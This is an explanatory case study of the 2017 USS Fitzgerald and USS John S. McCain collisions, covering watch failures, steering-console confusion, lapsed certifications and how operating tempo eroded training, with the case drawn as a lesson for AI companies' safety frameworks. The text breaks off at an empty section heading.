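# The 2017 Seventh Fleet collisions and the erosion of operating discipline under pressure

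## What is the Seventh Fleet, and how was a ship supposed to be made ready for sea?

In June and August 2017, two destroyers of the US Navy's Seventh Fleet, the USS Fitzgerald and the USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships off Japan and near Singapore, and 17 sailors died. Investigators found serious mistakes by the people on watch. They also found that missions had taken up some of the time the Navy meant for training crews and repairing ships, and that ships had sailed with lapsed certifications so often that this had come to seem normal.

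This case is about operating discipline, which means doing the work to the written standard every time, even when that takes longer. One source of pressure on that discipline was operating tempo, or how much of the year a ship spends under way or on tasking. People who study AI companies look at this case because those companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards required before they train or release a model. Competition gives the companies reasons to hurry that work. The Navy had written standards, inspectors and experienced officers, and its records show in unusual detail how the standards eroded anyway.

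### The inquiries

Most of the public evidence comes from five places:

- The Navy's report of 1 November 2017 on what happened aboard each ship. Its senior officer, Admiral John Richardson, called both collisions preventable, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*.
- The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), a 60-day internal study under Admiral Philip Davidson, dated 26 October, of that year's four accidents in the Western Pacific and the training and scheduling behind them.
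- The Strategic Readiness Review of 3 December 2017, a 90-day study for the Secretary of the Navy that, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Releases Strategic Readiness Review* (2017), covered some 30 years of budgets, command arrangements and operating culture.
- Two accident reports from the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency outside the Navy: one of 2019, outlined in the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, and the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020).
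- A series of reports and testimonies from the Government Accountability Office, or GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress and which warned in May 2015 that the pace of overseas-based ships was limiting their training and maintenance.

Davidson was a serving admiral who ran Fleet Forces Command, one of the Navy's large headquarters. Michael Bayer, chairman of the Defense Business Board, and the retired admiral Gary Roughead led the Strategic Readiness Review, whose team included no serving admirals. The National Interest's *Who Watches the Watchers in the U.S. Navy?* called that review "quasi-independent" because Roughead had headed the Navy while some of the problems were developing. Defense News' *New SECNAV report criticizes Navy culture and top brass decisions* (2017) described Davidson's review as covering tactical causes and Bayer and Roughead's as covering the wider institution,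 but Davidson's team also gave a full chapter to how headquarters prepared and scheduled ships.

Bayer and Roughead were particularly concerned about what safety researchers call normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a standard because nothing bad has followed. Hindsight can distort any inquiry held after an accident. The GAO's 2015 and 2016 reports are valuable partly because the auditors wrote them before the fatal collisions.

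### The fleet and its ships

The Seventh Fleet is the US Navy's force in the Western Pacific. Its commander assigns ships to escort aircraft carriers, exercise with allied navies, stand ready to defend against ballistic missiles and show an American presence in the region. Many of the ships come from the United States for deployments of several months, while others are based in the region. The Navy has kept ships at Yokosuka, near Tokyo, since the Korean War, and in 1973 it began basing an aircraft carrier and its escorts there. A smaller port at Sasebo is home to amphibious ships and minesweepers.

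*Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), a GAO director's testimony to a Senate committee in September 2017, reported that 40 of the Navy's 277 ships had overseas home ports, twice as many as in 2006. Thirteen of them were at Yokosuka. The ships that matter here are the cruisers and destroyers, which protect a carrier from aircraft, missiles and submarines and can also strike targets on land. Those in Japan were among the most capable in the surface force but also among the oldest. The cruisers averaged 28 years old and the destroyers 21, so they needed long periods in the repair yard. On the night of her collision, the Fitzgerald had 293 crew members aboard and 22 other people who were there for particular jobs.

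Basing ships in Japan avoids the long passage across the Pacific and keeps them close to any crisis in the region. Their crews also get to know the local waters and the allied navies. The Navy considered this an efficient way to keep ships overseas. The GAO agreed that it provided more days of presence in the region, but found that it cost more and that the extra days came mainly from shortening training and maintenance periods.

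### Who does what on a watch

The crew controls a destroyer from two spaces. On the bridge, sailors steer the ship and can see the water. In the Combat Information Center, a room inside the ship, sailors track aircraft and other vessels by radar and other sensors, and part of their job is to tell the bridge crew what is nearby.

The commanding officer is responsible for everything aboard but has to sleep, so the crew runs the ship in shifts, called watches, of four or five hours. On each watch, an officer of the deck takes charge of the ship's safe movement and answers to the commanding officer. Standing orders set out when that officer must call the commanding officer, and night orders adjust them for a particular night. According to the NTSB, the Fitzgerald's officer of the deck had to call if another vessel's closest point of approach, the smallest distance at which the two ships would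 pass, would be under three nautical miles.

The officer of the deck gives orders to the conning officer, who passes them on to the helmsman. Conning officer is an entry-level post in which young officers learn to drive a ship. The helmsman can work both the rudder and the engine throttles from one console. When that is too much for one person, the captain can have a second sailor, the lee helmsman, take the throttles at a neighboring station. This handover went badly wrong aboard the John S. McCain. A junior officer of the deck, a quartermaster who plots the ship's position and a boatswain's mate who supervises the enlisted sailors complete the team. The team is larger than the one on the container ship that the Fitzgerald hit, which had two people on its bridge.

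A tactical action officer is in charge of the Combat Information Center. The surface warfare coordinator there has the most important role in avoiding collisions. The coordinator tracks surrounding ships using radar, a night-vision camera and the identification signals that merchant ships broadcast, and warns the bridge of any that might cross the destroyer's path. The Fitzgerald's standing orders required the bridge and the Combat Information Center to work out separately how close each nearby vessel would come, so that comparing their results should reveal a mistake by either one.

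### Qualification and certification

The Navy checks people and ships separately, and the two words for this are easy to confuse.

A qualification certifies that a person can stand a particular watch. To earn one, a sailor or officer works through a booklet of tasks for that position, showing a more experienced person that she knows the equipment and can do the job. To become officer of the deck, she must also discuss the international rules for avoiding collisions, pass a written examination and work out on paper whether an approaching ship poses a risk. The commanding officer or his delegate then qualifies her. Anyone who transfers to another ship has to qualify again there, because the Navy had modernized its bridges piecemeal and even two ships of the same class could have different controls.

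Certification is the finding that a whole ship and crew can perform a mission area, such as navigation, seamanship or surface warfare, and it requires people from outside the ship. After a long stay in the yard, the ship's immediate superior, normally the staff of a destroyer squadron, sends assessors on sea trials to check whether the ship is safe for basic navigation. Trainers from the Afloat Training Group, which works for the commander of the Navy's surface forces, then take the crew through four stages in each mission area. They confirm that the equipment works, review the core skills with the crew, practice those skills on board, and hold a formal event at which the crew must perform set tasks. Seamanship tasks include recovering a person who has fallen overboard and mooring to a buoy, and navigation tasks include anchoring at a precise spot. Crews also train in simulators. During each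 captain's tour, the crew must complete 40 hours of bridge teamwork training for three watch teams.

A captain judges his own watchstanders and has a reason to be generous when he is short of people, so it is important that outsiders judge the ship. But Davidson's team found that, except in low visibility, none of the certification measures for navigation, seamanship or surface warfare graded how well the bridge and the Combat Information Center tracked other ships together. A crew could properly earn its certification without showing an assessor that the two teams could keep track of traffic in a crowded sea lane.

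### Two readiness cycles

Certifications expire, repairs fall due and experienced people move on, so the Navy prepares its ships in repeating cycles. For a cruiser or destroyer based in the United States, the cycle lasts 36 months. It begins with maintenance in a shipyard, when all the ship's certifications reset. The crew earns them again in a basic phase, then trains with the carrier and escorts of its group in an advanced phase. The ship deploys only after completing both phases, so training has its own time in the schedule before the mission. After deployment, the ship stays ready for the rest of the cycle in case the Navy needs it again. Navy officials told the GAO that, with few exceptions, US-based crews were completely qualified and certified before they sailed.

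Ships based in Japan followed a 24-month cycle with two parts, maintenance and sustainment. Whenever a ship was out of major maintenance she counted as available for missions. Routine repairs, training and any certification that had come due had to fit into windows between operations. The GAO compared how the Navy's planned schedules divided a ship's time:

| | Based in the United States | Based in Japan |
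| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of cycle | 36 months | 24 months |
| Maintenance | 18% | 33% |
| Training | 26% | 0% |
| Deployment | 19% | 67% |
| Sustainment | 36% | 0% |

Training for ships based in the United States works out to roughly nine months of a 36-month cycle. Ships based in Japan had a 24-month cycle. The Navy's planners called its second part, which lasted about 16 months, sustainment, while the auditors counted all of it as deployment. Crews were on call throughout that period, so the label made little difference to them.

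The zero means that nobody had reserved time for training, though crews in Japan still did some. Navy personnel described this to the auditors as "train on the margins": crews practiced while under way on other business or in the short gaps between trips. Some heavy maintenance also waited until the ship returned to a US home port, generally after seven to ten years.

The Navy's readiness manual still called for a Japan-based ship to maintain maximum readiness in training, equipment and crew, because orders could reach it at any time, as Pendleton pointed out. The cycle made that possible only if maintenance finished on schedule and missions left enough time for training. If maintenance ran three weeks late, the ship lost three weeks of either operations or training, and of the two, the plan set aside time only for operations.

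### Making ships ready and using them

Navy planners use "force generation" to mean the maintenance, training and certification that make ships ready, and "force employment" to mean using those ships on missions. Each has its own chain of command, and a ship's captain answers to both.

The administrative chain handles force generation, the work of getting ships ready for operations. For a destroyer, it runs from the squadron to the commander of the surface force, whose staff sets the exercises and supplies the trainers. The operational chain decides how ships are used. In the Western Pacific, it ran from US Pacific Command, which was responsible for all the services in the theater, through the Pacific Fleet to the Seventh Fleet and its ships. All three commands placed demands on the ships. Pacific Command listed more than 20 joint exercises a year and the Pacific Fleet nearly 150, and the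 Seventh Fleet also needed ships for escort duty and visits to partner countries.

When these requests exceeded the number of ready ships, officers higher up were supposed to rank them and drop some, or find more ships. The Joint Staff in Washington ran a process for settling such shortages between theaters, which could bring in ships from the United States. This system let commanders refuse a mission or pass it to someone else, but it depended on their knowing how many ships were actually ready and on someone being responsible for protecting the time needed to get them ready.

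That second condition was weak in Japan. The U.S. Navy's reviewers found that a single commander had to balance preparing the ships against using them, which made it unclear who was accountable for training and certification. They thought the tendency to send out ships without proper maintenance and training would likely persist until the Navy clearly divided the two responsibilities. A commander in that position would find it easier to postpone an exercise than to cancel a mission, because a cancellation brings a complaint from a superior that day, while a postponement may have no visible effect for months.

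### The plan for a lapsed certification

The Japanese cycle included a safeguard for a ship that could not renew a certification on time. Her captain had to submit a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan, a form that set out what was preventing certification, the risks of operating without it, the steps that would reduce those risks, and a plan for completing the certification. This applied when a mission had taken priority over the time needed to recertify, or when a shortage of people, training or working equipment prevented recertification.

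Suppose a destroyer's surface warfare certification expired while she was on a ballistic missile defense patrol. The captain would report that the patrol had taken the place of the exercises and that his teams were out of practice at tracking nearby ships. He might propose putting a senior officer in the Combat Information Center at night, or borrowing an experienced operator from a ship in the shipyard, and he would give dates for making up the missed exercises. His superiors would then decide whether those steps were enough for the intended mission. They could send the ship, give her an easier task, or hold her back until she had trained.

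If they sent her, she sailed under a waiver, which is permission to operate without having met a required standard. Most organizations that run dangerous equipment need something similar, because schedules slip and some missions cannot wait. The plan was meant to put the risk in writing for someone with the authority to refuse, and to give the exception an end date. Davidson's team wrote that such lapses should be rare, though by 2017 nearly every Japan-based ship had at least one. The safeguard also depended on the captain being frank about his ship's weaknesses and on headquarters being willing to give up a mission because of them.

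## What happened aboard the Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain?

The Fitzgerald left Yokosuka at 1130 on 16 June 2017, bound for the Philippines, with certifications to earn on the way out. The crew's shore leave had ended at 0600 that morning (times here are local and miles are nautical). They took on ammunition at an anchorage, then practiced helicopter landings until 2111 for an aviation certification. They then took the visiting trainers ashore in small boats, finishing at about 2300. Engineering drills for another certification were to start at 0600 the next day. The ship's officers had planned this schedule with their destroyer squadron's staff, and NTSB investigators thought such schedules were normal for ships based in Japan. The certification work, which was supposed to keep unready crews from sailing, took up hours that day when the crew might have slept.

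The officer of the deck for the watch from 2200 to 0200 had been up since 0400 and had napped for an hour. Her assistant, the junior officer of the deck, had been working since 0700 and had also napped for an hour. The tactical action officer in the Combat Information Center told investigators she had gotten no rest. One of her sailors, who operated the night-vision camera, was reportedly falling asleep, so his supervisor made him stand while he worked.

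The Navy's manning standard for a ship in the Fitzgerald's state of readiness assumed that each sailor could rest for eight hours a day. In 2013 the surface force recommended, but did not require, fixed watch hours so that sailors could sleep at the same time each day. The Fitzgerald's watch hours still changed from day to day. International rules give merchant crews at least ten hours of rest in every 24. The second officer of the ACX Crystal, the container ship that collided with the Fitzgerald, had rested for twelve and a half hours.

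### The captain leaves the bridge

The Fitzgerald's captain left the bridge for the night at about 2300. He had taken command only in May. The ship had spent most of 2016 in the yard, and he knew his watch teams were inexperienced, so he and his officers had gone through at least six versions of the watch list to put senior people in the controlling posts. Before he left, he doubled the distance the ship could stray from her planned track before the officer of the deck had to call him. He told investigators he wanted to give her more room to avoid traffic and hoped to "get a little more sleep before the next day." He did not change the three-mile rule for calling him about other ships.

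The captain had the authority to change his night orders, but his planning for the transit fell short of the written standard. Navy policy called for a risk assessment of every activity, and investigators found one for leaving port but none for the night passage out to sea. The executive officer, who was second-in-command, and the captain each discussed the route separately with the navigator, but nobody briefed the watch. The route crossed the traffic for Tokyo Bay in an area that a US government planning guide noted for heavy traffic and frequent collisions. According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, released that November, the planned track also did not account for the traffic separation schemes, which are lanes that local authorities set to keep streams of ships apart. Key supervisors on watch did not know that the schemes were there.

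The executive officer went to bed too. He told investigators that he did not trust the officer of the deck, whom he rated as below average, and that he had never said so to the captain. He was relying on the surface warfare coordinator in the Combat Information Center to back her up. The coordinator described his involvement with the bridge as "somewhat limited." When investigators asked the executive officer why he had not stayed up, he said he was tired and thinking about the drills at 0600.

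Everyone on the watch was qualified for his or her post, but the officer of the deck had stood only three or four bridge watches in these waters. Her assistant had stood none there, and the conning officer, who had joined the Navy that January, was standing his first.

### Ships that nobody reported

At about 0033 the officer of the deck called the captain about a group of ships ahead, as the standing orders required. The Navy's timeline lists five other occasions between 2350 and 0108 when ships came within three miles and nobody called him. On the last occasion, the destroyer crossed the bow of one ship at about 650 yards while traveling at 20 knots. The Navy found that the watch had made none of the required calculations of course and speed for these vessels. By the time the ACX Crystal came into view, the watch had been ignoring both rules for more than an hour without an accident.

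Seven people in the Combat Information Center were responsible for tracking surface ships. Several of them told investigators that no vessel had come close enough to need plotting, but saved images from the ship's navigation display showed numerous vessels inside the captain's limits. The camera operator said he had seen 80 to 100 ships during the watch. The room's main radar was cluttered, and the coordinator did not tell his supervisors, who could have sent for a technician. He and his assistant also did not switch to the bridge's radar, which was available to them and showed the ships missing from their own. The Navy's investigators thought that supervisors and operators had come to accept radar trouble as routine. They also found that watchstanders did not understand the basics of radar.

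The Fitzgerald was hard for others to identify because it was receiving merchant ships' identification signals without sending its own. That was normal Navy practice at the time, but the captain's standing orders required the crew to transmit in heavy traffic.

### Twenty-two minutes

At 0108 the officer of the deck saw two ships on the bridge radar, about 12 miles away on the starboard bow. She had trouble getting the radar to track them. In fact, three merchant ships were approaching, all heading toward Tokyo Bay on roughly parallel courses. The Wan Hai 266 was the nearest, the ACX Crystal was about two miles beyond her, and the Maersk Evora was about four miles beyond that.

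Under the international collision rules, a ship in a crossing like this must keep out of the way of any ship on her starboard, or right-hand, side. She must act early and, if possible, avoid crossing ahead. The other ship must hold her course and speed, but may act once it is clear that the first ship is not doing enough. The Fitzgerald had all three ships to starboard, so she had to give way to all of them. According to the NTSB, a substantial turn to the right or a reduction in speed would have taken her safely behind the ACX Crystal.

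By about 0112 the officer of the deck could see the lights of an approaching ship. In the Combat Information Center, the surface warfare coordinator had gone to the restroom. He came back between 0115 and 0120, scanned his radar and saw nothing. Meanwhile, the ACX Crystal was making a planned 20-degree turn to the left, which it finished at 0119, about six and a half miles from the destroyer.

The Navy found that the lookouts were watching only the port side. At about 0120 the junior officer of the deck went out to the starboard side and looked at the ACX Crystal through large binoculars. She urged the officer of the deck to slow down, but the officer of the deck answered that slowing would make the situation worse. The officer of the deck considered turning right, behind the other ships, but rejected the idea because it would take the destroyer toward land, which was more than eight miles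 off. Her radar was by now tracking a ship that she took for the ACX Crystal, and it showed that ship passing astern at about 1,500 yards, a quarter of the distance at which she had to call the captain. She told investigators that she had planned to report it after the fact. The NTSB thought that if she had called, the captain would probably have made her act in time.

The deck log recorded an order at 0122 to change course from 190 to 200 degrees, a small turn to the right that no one could explain to investigators. From the ships' recorded movements, the NTSB calculated that the Fitzgerald would have crossed about half a mile ahead of the ACX Crystal on the old course, but the new course led to a collision. The Navy's 2017 account has the destroyer holding 190 degrees throughout. The NTSB's version is more convincing because radar data saved aboard the Wan Hai 266 also showed the turn.

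At 0127:35, about three minutes before impact, the ACX Crystal's second officer flashed a signal lamp at the Fitzgerald. No one aboard the destroyer remembered seeing it. The ships were closing at about 50 feet per second. By her own account, the officer of the deck had about a minute left when she saw the container ship's superstructure and realized that the Fitzgerald would not clear it. She ordered a hard turn to the right, cancelled the order before the conning officer could pass it on, and then ordered a hard turn to the left and top speed. The boatswain's mate of the watch grabbed the wheel from the helmsman and turned it. The Navy's timeline puts her orders at 0127 and his intervention at 0129. Engine records show that the throttles did not move until 0130:06, and the ships collided at 0130:32.

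The crews of the Fitzgerald and the container ship ACX Crystal did not try to radio each other before the collision. The collision rules prescribe at least five short whistle blasts when a crew doubts what another ship is doing, but neither crew gave the signal. The Fitzgerald's bridge team never sounded the collision alarm, so the sailors asleep below had no warning.

The ACX Crystal displaced about six times as much as the destroyer. Her underwater bow tore a hole about 13 feet by 17 in the Fitzgerald's starboard side, beside a sleeping compartment with 35 sailors. Survivors estimated that the compartment was nearly full of water within 30 to 60 seconds. They woke one another and lined up for the ladder in water up to their necks. Two sailors who had already got out stayed at the bottom of the ladder to help the others until the water drove them up. Twenty-eight escaped and seven died,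 the youngest aged 19. Higher up, the container ship's bow had crushed the captain's cabin. Five sailors forced the door with a sledgehammer, a kettlebell and their own weight, and a rescue party found the captain hanging from the side of the ship. The NTSB put the damage to the destroyer at more than $300 million. No one on the ACX Crystal was hurt.

### Who was responsible for the first collision

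The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the Fitzgerald bridge team's failure to take early and substantial action when their ship had the duty to give way. It listed several contributing causes: poor communication and cooperation among the watchstanders, the captain's insufficient planning for the hazards of the route, and the Navy's ineffective oversight of the ship's schedule, training and fatigue. It also found that the ACX Crystal's watch officer contributed by detecting the destroyer late and doing too little once he was unsure what it would do.

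The ACX Crystal's second officer shared the blame, but his share was smaller because the rules put the first duty to act on the Fitzgerald. He could see the Fitzgerald's echo but never set his radar to track it, and his ship's heading began to change only about a minute before impact. He had some excuse, since the Fitzgerald was designed to return a small radar echo, and she broadcast no signal that would have given him a name to call on the radio. However, the crew of the Wan Hai 266 had been tracking her by radar since 0114, when she was 7.3 miles from them.

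Investigators disagreed about which ship the officer of the deck had been watching. The Japan Transport Safety Board thought the destroyer's crew had probably not kept a proper lookout for the ACX Crystal because they were watching another container ship to the north of it. The board had less evidence, since the United States did not let its investigators interview the crew (The Japan Times, 2019). The Navy also believed that the officer had confused the ACX Crystal with another vessel. The NTSB compared recorded images from three ships and thought she had probably been tracking the ACX Crystal. If so, she knew where the danger was and was comfortable with a gap of three quarters of a mile. In either case, a call to the captain or an independent calculation from the Combat Information Center could have caught her error, and the standing orders required both.

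USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017) reproduces the Navy's summary of its findings, which attributes the Fitzgerald's collision to "an accumulation of smaller errors over time." The crew had nearly hit another ship in mid-May, and the Navy found that the ship's leaders had made no effort to learn why.

### The John S. McCain nears Singapore

The John S. McCain had left Yokosuka on 26 May for a six-month deployment. Before dawn on 21 August she was approaching the Singapore Strait on her way to a port visit. More than 200 ships a day pass through the straits there. The sea was calm and her equipment was working. Unlike the Fitzgerald, she had her senior officers on the bridge. The captain had been there since 0115 and the executive officer since 0430. The Naval Safety Command counted 14 watchstanders, including the captain.

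When a Navy ship passes through a narrow channel to enter port, she normally sets a sea and anchor detail, a larger watch that includes people with special qualifications in navigation and ship handling. The McCain's captain chose to set it at 0600 instead of 0500 so that the crew could rest, although the ship would enter the strait's traffic lanes at about 0520. His executive officer, navigator and senior watch officer had all recommended setting the detail in good time, and the Navy's summary in USNI News faulted him for disregarding them. The watch had included one extra person for navigation and another for keeping track of shipping since 0418, but this did not change who was at the controls. According to *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, the Navy expected a master helmsman and a qualified engineering sailor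 to be at the controls for a passage this congested.

Both captains made their decisions to allow for more sleep. The Fitzgerald's captain relaxed a reporting limit so that his watch would call him less often, and the John S. McCain's captain delayed calling his most skilled people to their stations. The problem was real, but both captains weakened a safeguard just before their ships reached heavy traffic.

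### How the steering console worked

The John S. McCain's steering and propulsion controls dated from 2016. The crew could steer from five places. The two that matter most are the helm and lee helm stations, side by side on the bridge console. A third was aft steering, a backup in case the main controls failed.

In the steering controls' computer-assisted manual mode, the wheel sent its orders to the rudder through a computer, with a safeguard against transferring control by accident. Backup manual mode bypassed the computer, used analog circuits, and removed that safeguard. Any station could then take over the steering without the helmsman's agreement, and he might not notice. The captain had ordered backup manual mode at 0436. Soule, who summarized the NTSB's report on his blog, noted that it was the ship's typical setting. The NTSB later recommended that destroyers with this system use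 the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. It also asked the Navy to follow a published design standard when it modernized such controls, which suggests that it did not blame the confusion on the sailors alone.

The ship had two propeller shafts, each with its own throttle. The crew normally kept the throttles "ganged," or coupled, so that moving one moved both. Transferring the throttles to another station uncoupled them, and the sailor who took over had to couple them again.

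### Three minutes in the strait

At about 0519 the captain noticed the helmsman struggling to hold course against a current while also adjusting speed. He ordered the crew to divide the work, leaving steering with the helmsman and moving throttle control to the lee helm station. Captains often gave this order in busy water, but the navigation brief had not covered it. The destroyer was making about 20 knots and overtaking slower ships, including the Alnic MC, a tanker carrying about 12,000 tons of fuel oil at less than half that speed. Professional Mariner reported that the main helmsman had been about to eat breakfast. He took the throttles at the lee helm station, and another sailor sat down at the wheel.

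The sailors transferred control of the port throttle first. At 0520:39, before they had transferred the starboard throttle, control of the steering also passed to the lee helm station. It is unclear who transferred it. According to Soule's summary, both the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate of the watch said they had been trying to transfer only the throttles.

The sailor at the wheel found that he could no longer steer the ship and reported a loss of steering. The steering worked throughout, but control had passed to the lee helmsman sitting next to him, and neither of them knew it. The transfer had also centered the rudder. The ship had needed between one and four degrees of right rudder to stay on course, and without it the ship began to swing left, toward the tanker.

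The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau reconstructed the next few minutes from the ship's data:

| Time | Course | Speed in knots | Aboard the destroyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0518 | 230° | about 20 | One sailor is handling both wheel and throttles |
| 0521 | 228° | 18.6 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering |
| 0522 | 216° | 18.6 | The captain orders 10 knots, and later 5 |
| 0523 | 194° | 15.8 | Aft steering has control, and the tanker is 0.18 miles away |
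| 0523:25 | 183° | 13.8 | The helmsman has briefly taken control back |
| 0523:43 | 177° | 11.8 | The crew applies right rudder |

Slowing down made the turn sharper. The lee helmsman did not realize that the throttles had come uncoupled, and he slowed only the port shaft. According to the Navy, the starboard shaft stayed at the setting for 20 knots for another 68 seconds. The greater thrust on the right side swung the bow further left. By 0523 the ship was turning at about half a degree per second, twice as fast as two minutes earlier.

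The sailors in aft steering then made things worse while following an emergency routine. They took control and turned the rudder 33 degrees to port to test that it worked, but did not center it before switching to the computer-assisted mode. In the Singapore timeline, steering control changed hands at least four times in about three minutes, and investigators thought this had probably left the bridge team confused about who had it. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) attributed the turn to the combination of the apparent loss of steering, the mismatched throttles, and this brief but large rudder movement.

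Right rudder had almost stopped the swing when the Alnic MC's bow struck the destroyer's port side, two seconds before 0524.

The McCain's crew followed part of the procedure for a loss of steering. They announced the loss over the ship's loudspeakers, shifted control to aft steering and lit two red lights, one above the other, the signal for a ship that cannot maneuver normally. They did not warn nearby traffic, as the procedure also required, and they never sounded the whistle. The Singapore investigators pointed out that no one on the bridge checked whether the steering had failed.

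The earlier mistake, during the transfer itself, is harder to call a breach of written procedure, because the written procedures were poor and sailors had little to follow. The NTSB recommended that the Navy add procedures for shifting steering and thrust between stations to the bridge instructions, and procedures for coupling and uncoupling the throttles to the technical manuals.

### The tanker's bridge

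Company safety rules required the Alnic MC to have five people on the bridge and to use manual steering in the Singapore Strait, but its master began the passage with four people and the autopilot on. At about 0520 one of the four, the lookout, felt ill and went to his cabin. The chief officer spent part of the approach calling the port's pilots to confirm an arrival time that the master had already sent. The master told investigators that this transit was no different from his earlier ones. The investigators could not explain why the company's audits had missed the short-handed watch.

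The tanker's master had seen the destroyer coming up from behind and had tried to track it by radar, but the signal kept dropping out. He did not ask the chief officer to try the second radar. Because the John S. McCain was overtaking him, he was right at first to hold his course and speed. When the destroyer began to turn across his path, he thought it was crossing his bow on purpose and was fast enough to get clear. The Navy reported that neither ship tried to make radio contact, but the tanker's voice recorder captured the master calling the destroyer at about 0521 on the channel the pilots used, with no recorded reply. He made no whistle signal. The engine order changed from full ahead to half ahead only about 14 seconds before the collision, and to stop about 40 seconds after it.

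Singapore's investigators had another experienced mariner face the same situation in a simulator. He too slowed down rather than turning, but he ordered the engines full astern. This supports their view that the tanker's master chose a reasonable response but carried it out too weakly. However, a single simulator run is weak evidence, the mariner knew that something was being tested, and the master had less than three minutes to respond once the destroyer began to turn.

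The tanker's underwater bow made a hole 28 feet across in the John S. McCain, extending above and below the waterline. All ten sailors who died had been in one sleeping compartment. The NTSB counted 48 injured. Its case page lists over $100 million in damage to the destroyer and about $225,000 to the tanker, but its August 2019 press release lists "$1.2 M" in total property damage. The higher figure fits a hole of that size far better, and it also appears in the summary of the NTSB's final report that PassageMaker reprinted.

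### The sailors from the Antietam

Three of the John S. McCain's watchstanders were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had different steering controls. They had to qualify again aboard the John S. McCain, but two were listed as qualified on the day they reported for duty. A day seems too short to learn a new console and work through a booklet of supervised tasks.

The Navy told Singapore's investigators that the borrowed sailors had received no training specific to the ship. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau thought this might have contributed to the collision. The permanent crew were not well prepared either. Several watchstanders lacked basic knowledge of the steering system, especially of how to transfer steering and thrust between stations. The people responsible for training them did not know enough to run the qualification program rigorously, and the most senior officer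 in charge of those standards did not understand the transfer procedure. Soule noted that the ship's qualification standard did not require sailors to demonstrate a transfer between bridge stations. A sailor could therefore have completed every task properly without ever performing the operation that went wrong that morning.

### What investigators concluded about the second collision

In the Fitzgerald case, the NTSB named the bridge team's failure to act as the probable cause and the Navy's oversight as a contributing factor. For the John S. McCain, it named the Navy's lack of effective operational oversight as the probable cause, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge operating procedures. The contributing factors were the bridge team's loss of situational awareness, their failure to follow the emergency procedures, and the use of backup manual mode. The difference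 makes sense because the Fitzgerald's officer of the deck did not follow clear rules, while the John S. McCain's helmsmen had a console they did not understand and instructions that did not explain it.

The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, whose reports do not assign blame, focused more on the events themselves. It found that the collision happened because the John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of the tanker Alnic MC after a series of missteps in transferring propulsion control. It attributed the missteps to the crew's probable lack of knowledge of the steering system, which resulted from inadequate training and familiarization. It also found that the tanker's actions were not enough to avoid the collision.

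The Navy's published findings put more weight on the people aboard. In its summary, the Navy blamed the second collision primarily on "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance." It withheld its command and admiralty investigations to protect the government's position in future lawsuits, and the reports it published in their place covered only its own ships' mistakes. Even so, the Navy acknowledged in the same summary a failure that began well before that morning. No one on the bridge, including the captain and the executive officer, had the training to operate the console correctly when steering seemed to fail.

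## How did operations crowd out training and maintenance, and who warned of it?

The time those crews had to learn their equipment had been shrinking for years. In 2017 the Navy had 279 ships, roughly half as many as in 1987, but it kept about the same number deployed. The share of the fleet on deployment had about doubled, so each ship had to deploy more often or for longer. Navy reviewers under Admiral Davidson found that demands on surface ships kept growing even as the number of ships fell.

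The Navy was also saving money on personnel. In 2001 it began to cut the crews of surface ships under an initiative called optimal manning, on the assumption that more efficient routines would need fewer sailors. In 2003 it closed its 16-week course for new surface officers and sent them straight to their ships with the curriculum on compact discs. After about a year aboard, they went ashore for three weeks of instruction, mostly in ship handling. By 2008 the Navy had recognized that the discs were inadequate and added a three-week introduction, and in 2012 it replaced the short courses with an eight-week one. Until then, the reduced crews had been responsible for much of the teaching.

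Money was also tight because Congress capped defense spending in the Budget Control Act of 2011 and often failed to pass a budget on time. It relied instead on continuing resolutions, stopgap laws that hold spending near the previous year's level. At a January 2018 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Surface Warfare* (2019), Representative Joe Courtney said that the government had spent eight of the previous twelve months under such laws. Uncertain budgets led the Navy to put off repairs, which then added work to a later shipyard period.

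The budget had only an indirect effect in Japan. Davidson's team found that, apart from crewing, direct funding for the readiness of the Japan-based ships had not contributed to the accidents. But the Navy as a whole was short of money to get ships ready, so too few US-based ships were available to help.

Congress had also used conditions in its spending bills to stop the Navy from putting the manning, training and equipping of all its ships under one command. According to Courtney, the House voted unanimously in 2016 to drop the restriction, but the Senate restored it. The Pacific Fleet therefore continued both to deploy its ships and to decide when they were ready.

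### Demand in the Western Pacific after 2015

From 2015, commanders in the region asked for many more ships for missile defense patrols and to show an American presence, because North Korea was testing ballistic missiles and China was expanding into disputed waters. They also took ships at short notice for exercises and trials of new methods, which the Navy called dynamic tasking. The requests came from several headquarters and nobody consistently ranked them; Davidson's team wrote that "every task was a priority."

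The Seventh Fleet's staff had used scheduling conferences to assign ships to tasks. As demand grew, they let the practice lapse and held no conferences after November 2016. The lack of planning did harm beyond the extra work. A captain who knows that his ship will be in port for three weeks can book outside trainers, send sailors to courses and order parts. If new orders may arrive at any time, he can arrange very little of this, even if the ship stays in port for the same three weeks.

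The fleet's cruisers and destroyers averaged 116 days under way in 2015 and 162 in 2016, an increase of 40 percent. That left 204 days in 2016 for everything else, including major shipyard work, routine repairs, shore-based training and most of the crew's rest, 18 percent fewer than the 249 days left in 2015.

These averages cover only 11 ships in 2015 and 12 in 2016, and any ship in the yard lowers them. The Fitzgerald was in the yard for most of 2016, so some of the others must have been at sea for more than 162 days. Two years are also too few to show a trend, because 2015 may have been unusually quiet.

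People on the Japan-based ships and at their headquarters generally believed that a high pace of operations kept crews proficient. Crews do get better at what they do every day, but a crew on a missile defense patrol does not practice responding to a loss of steering in a crowded strait unless someone sets aside time for it. Formal certification exercises also needed assessors aboard.

### Repairs and training that did not happen

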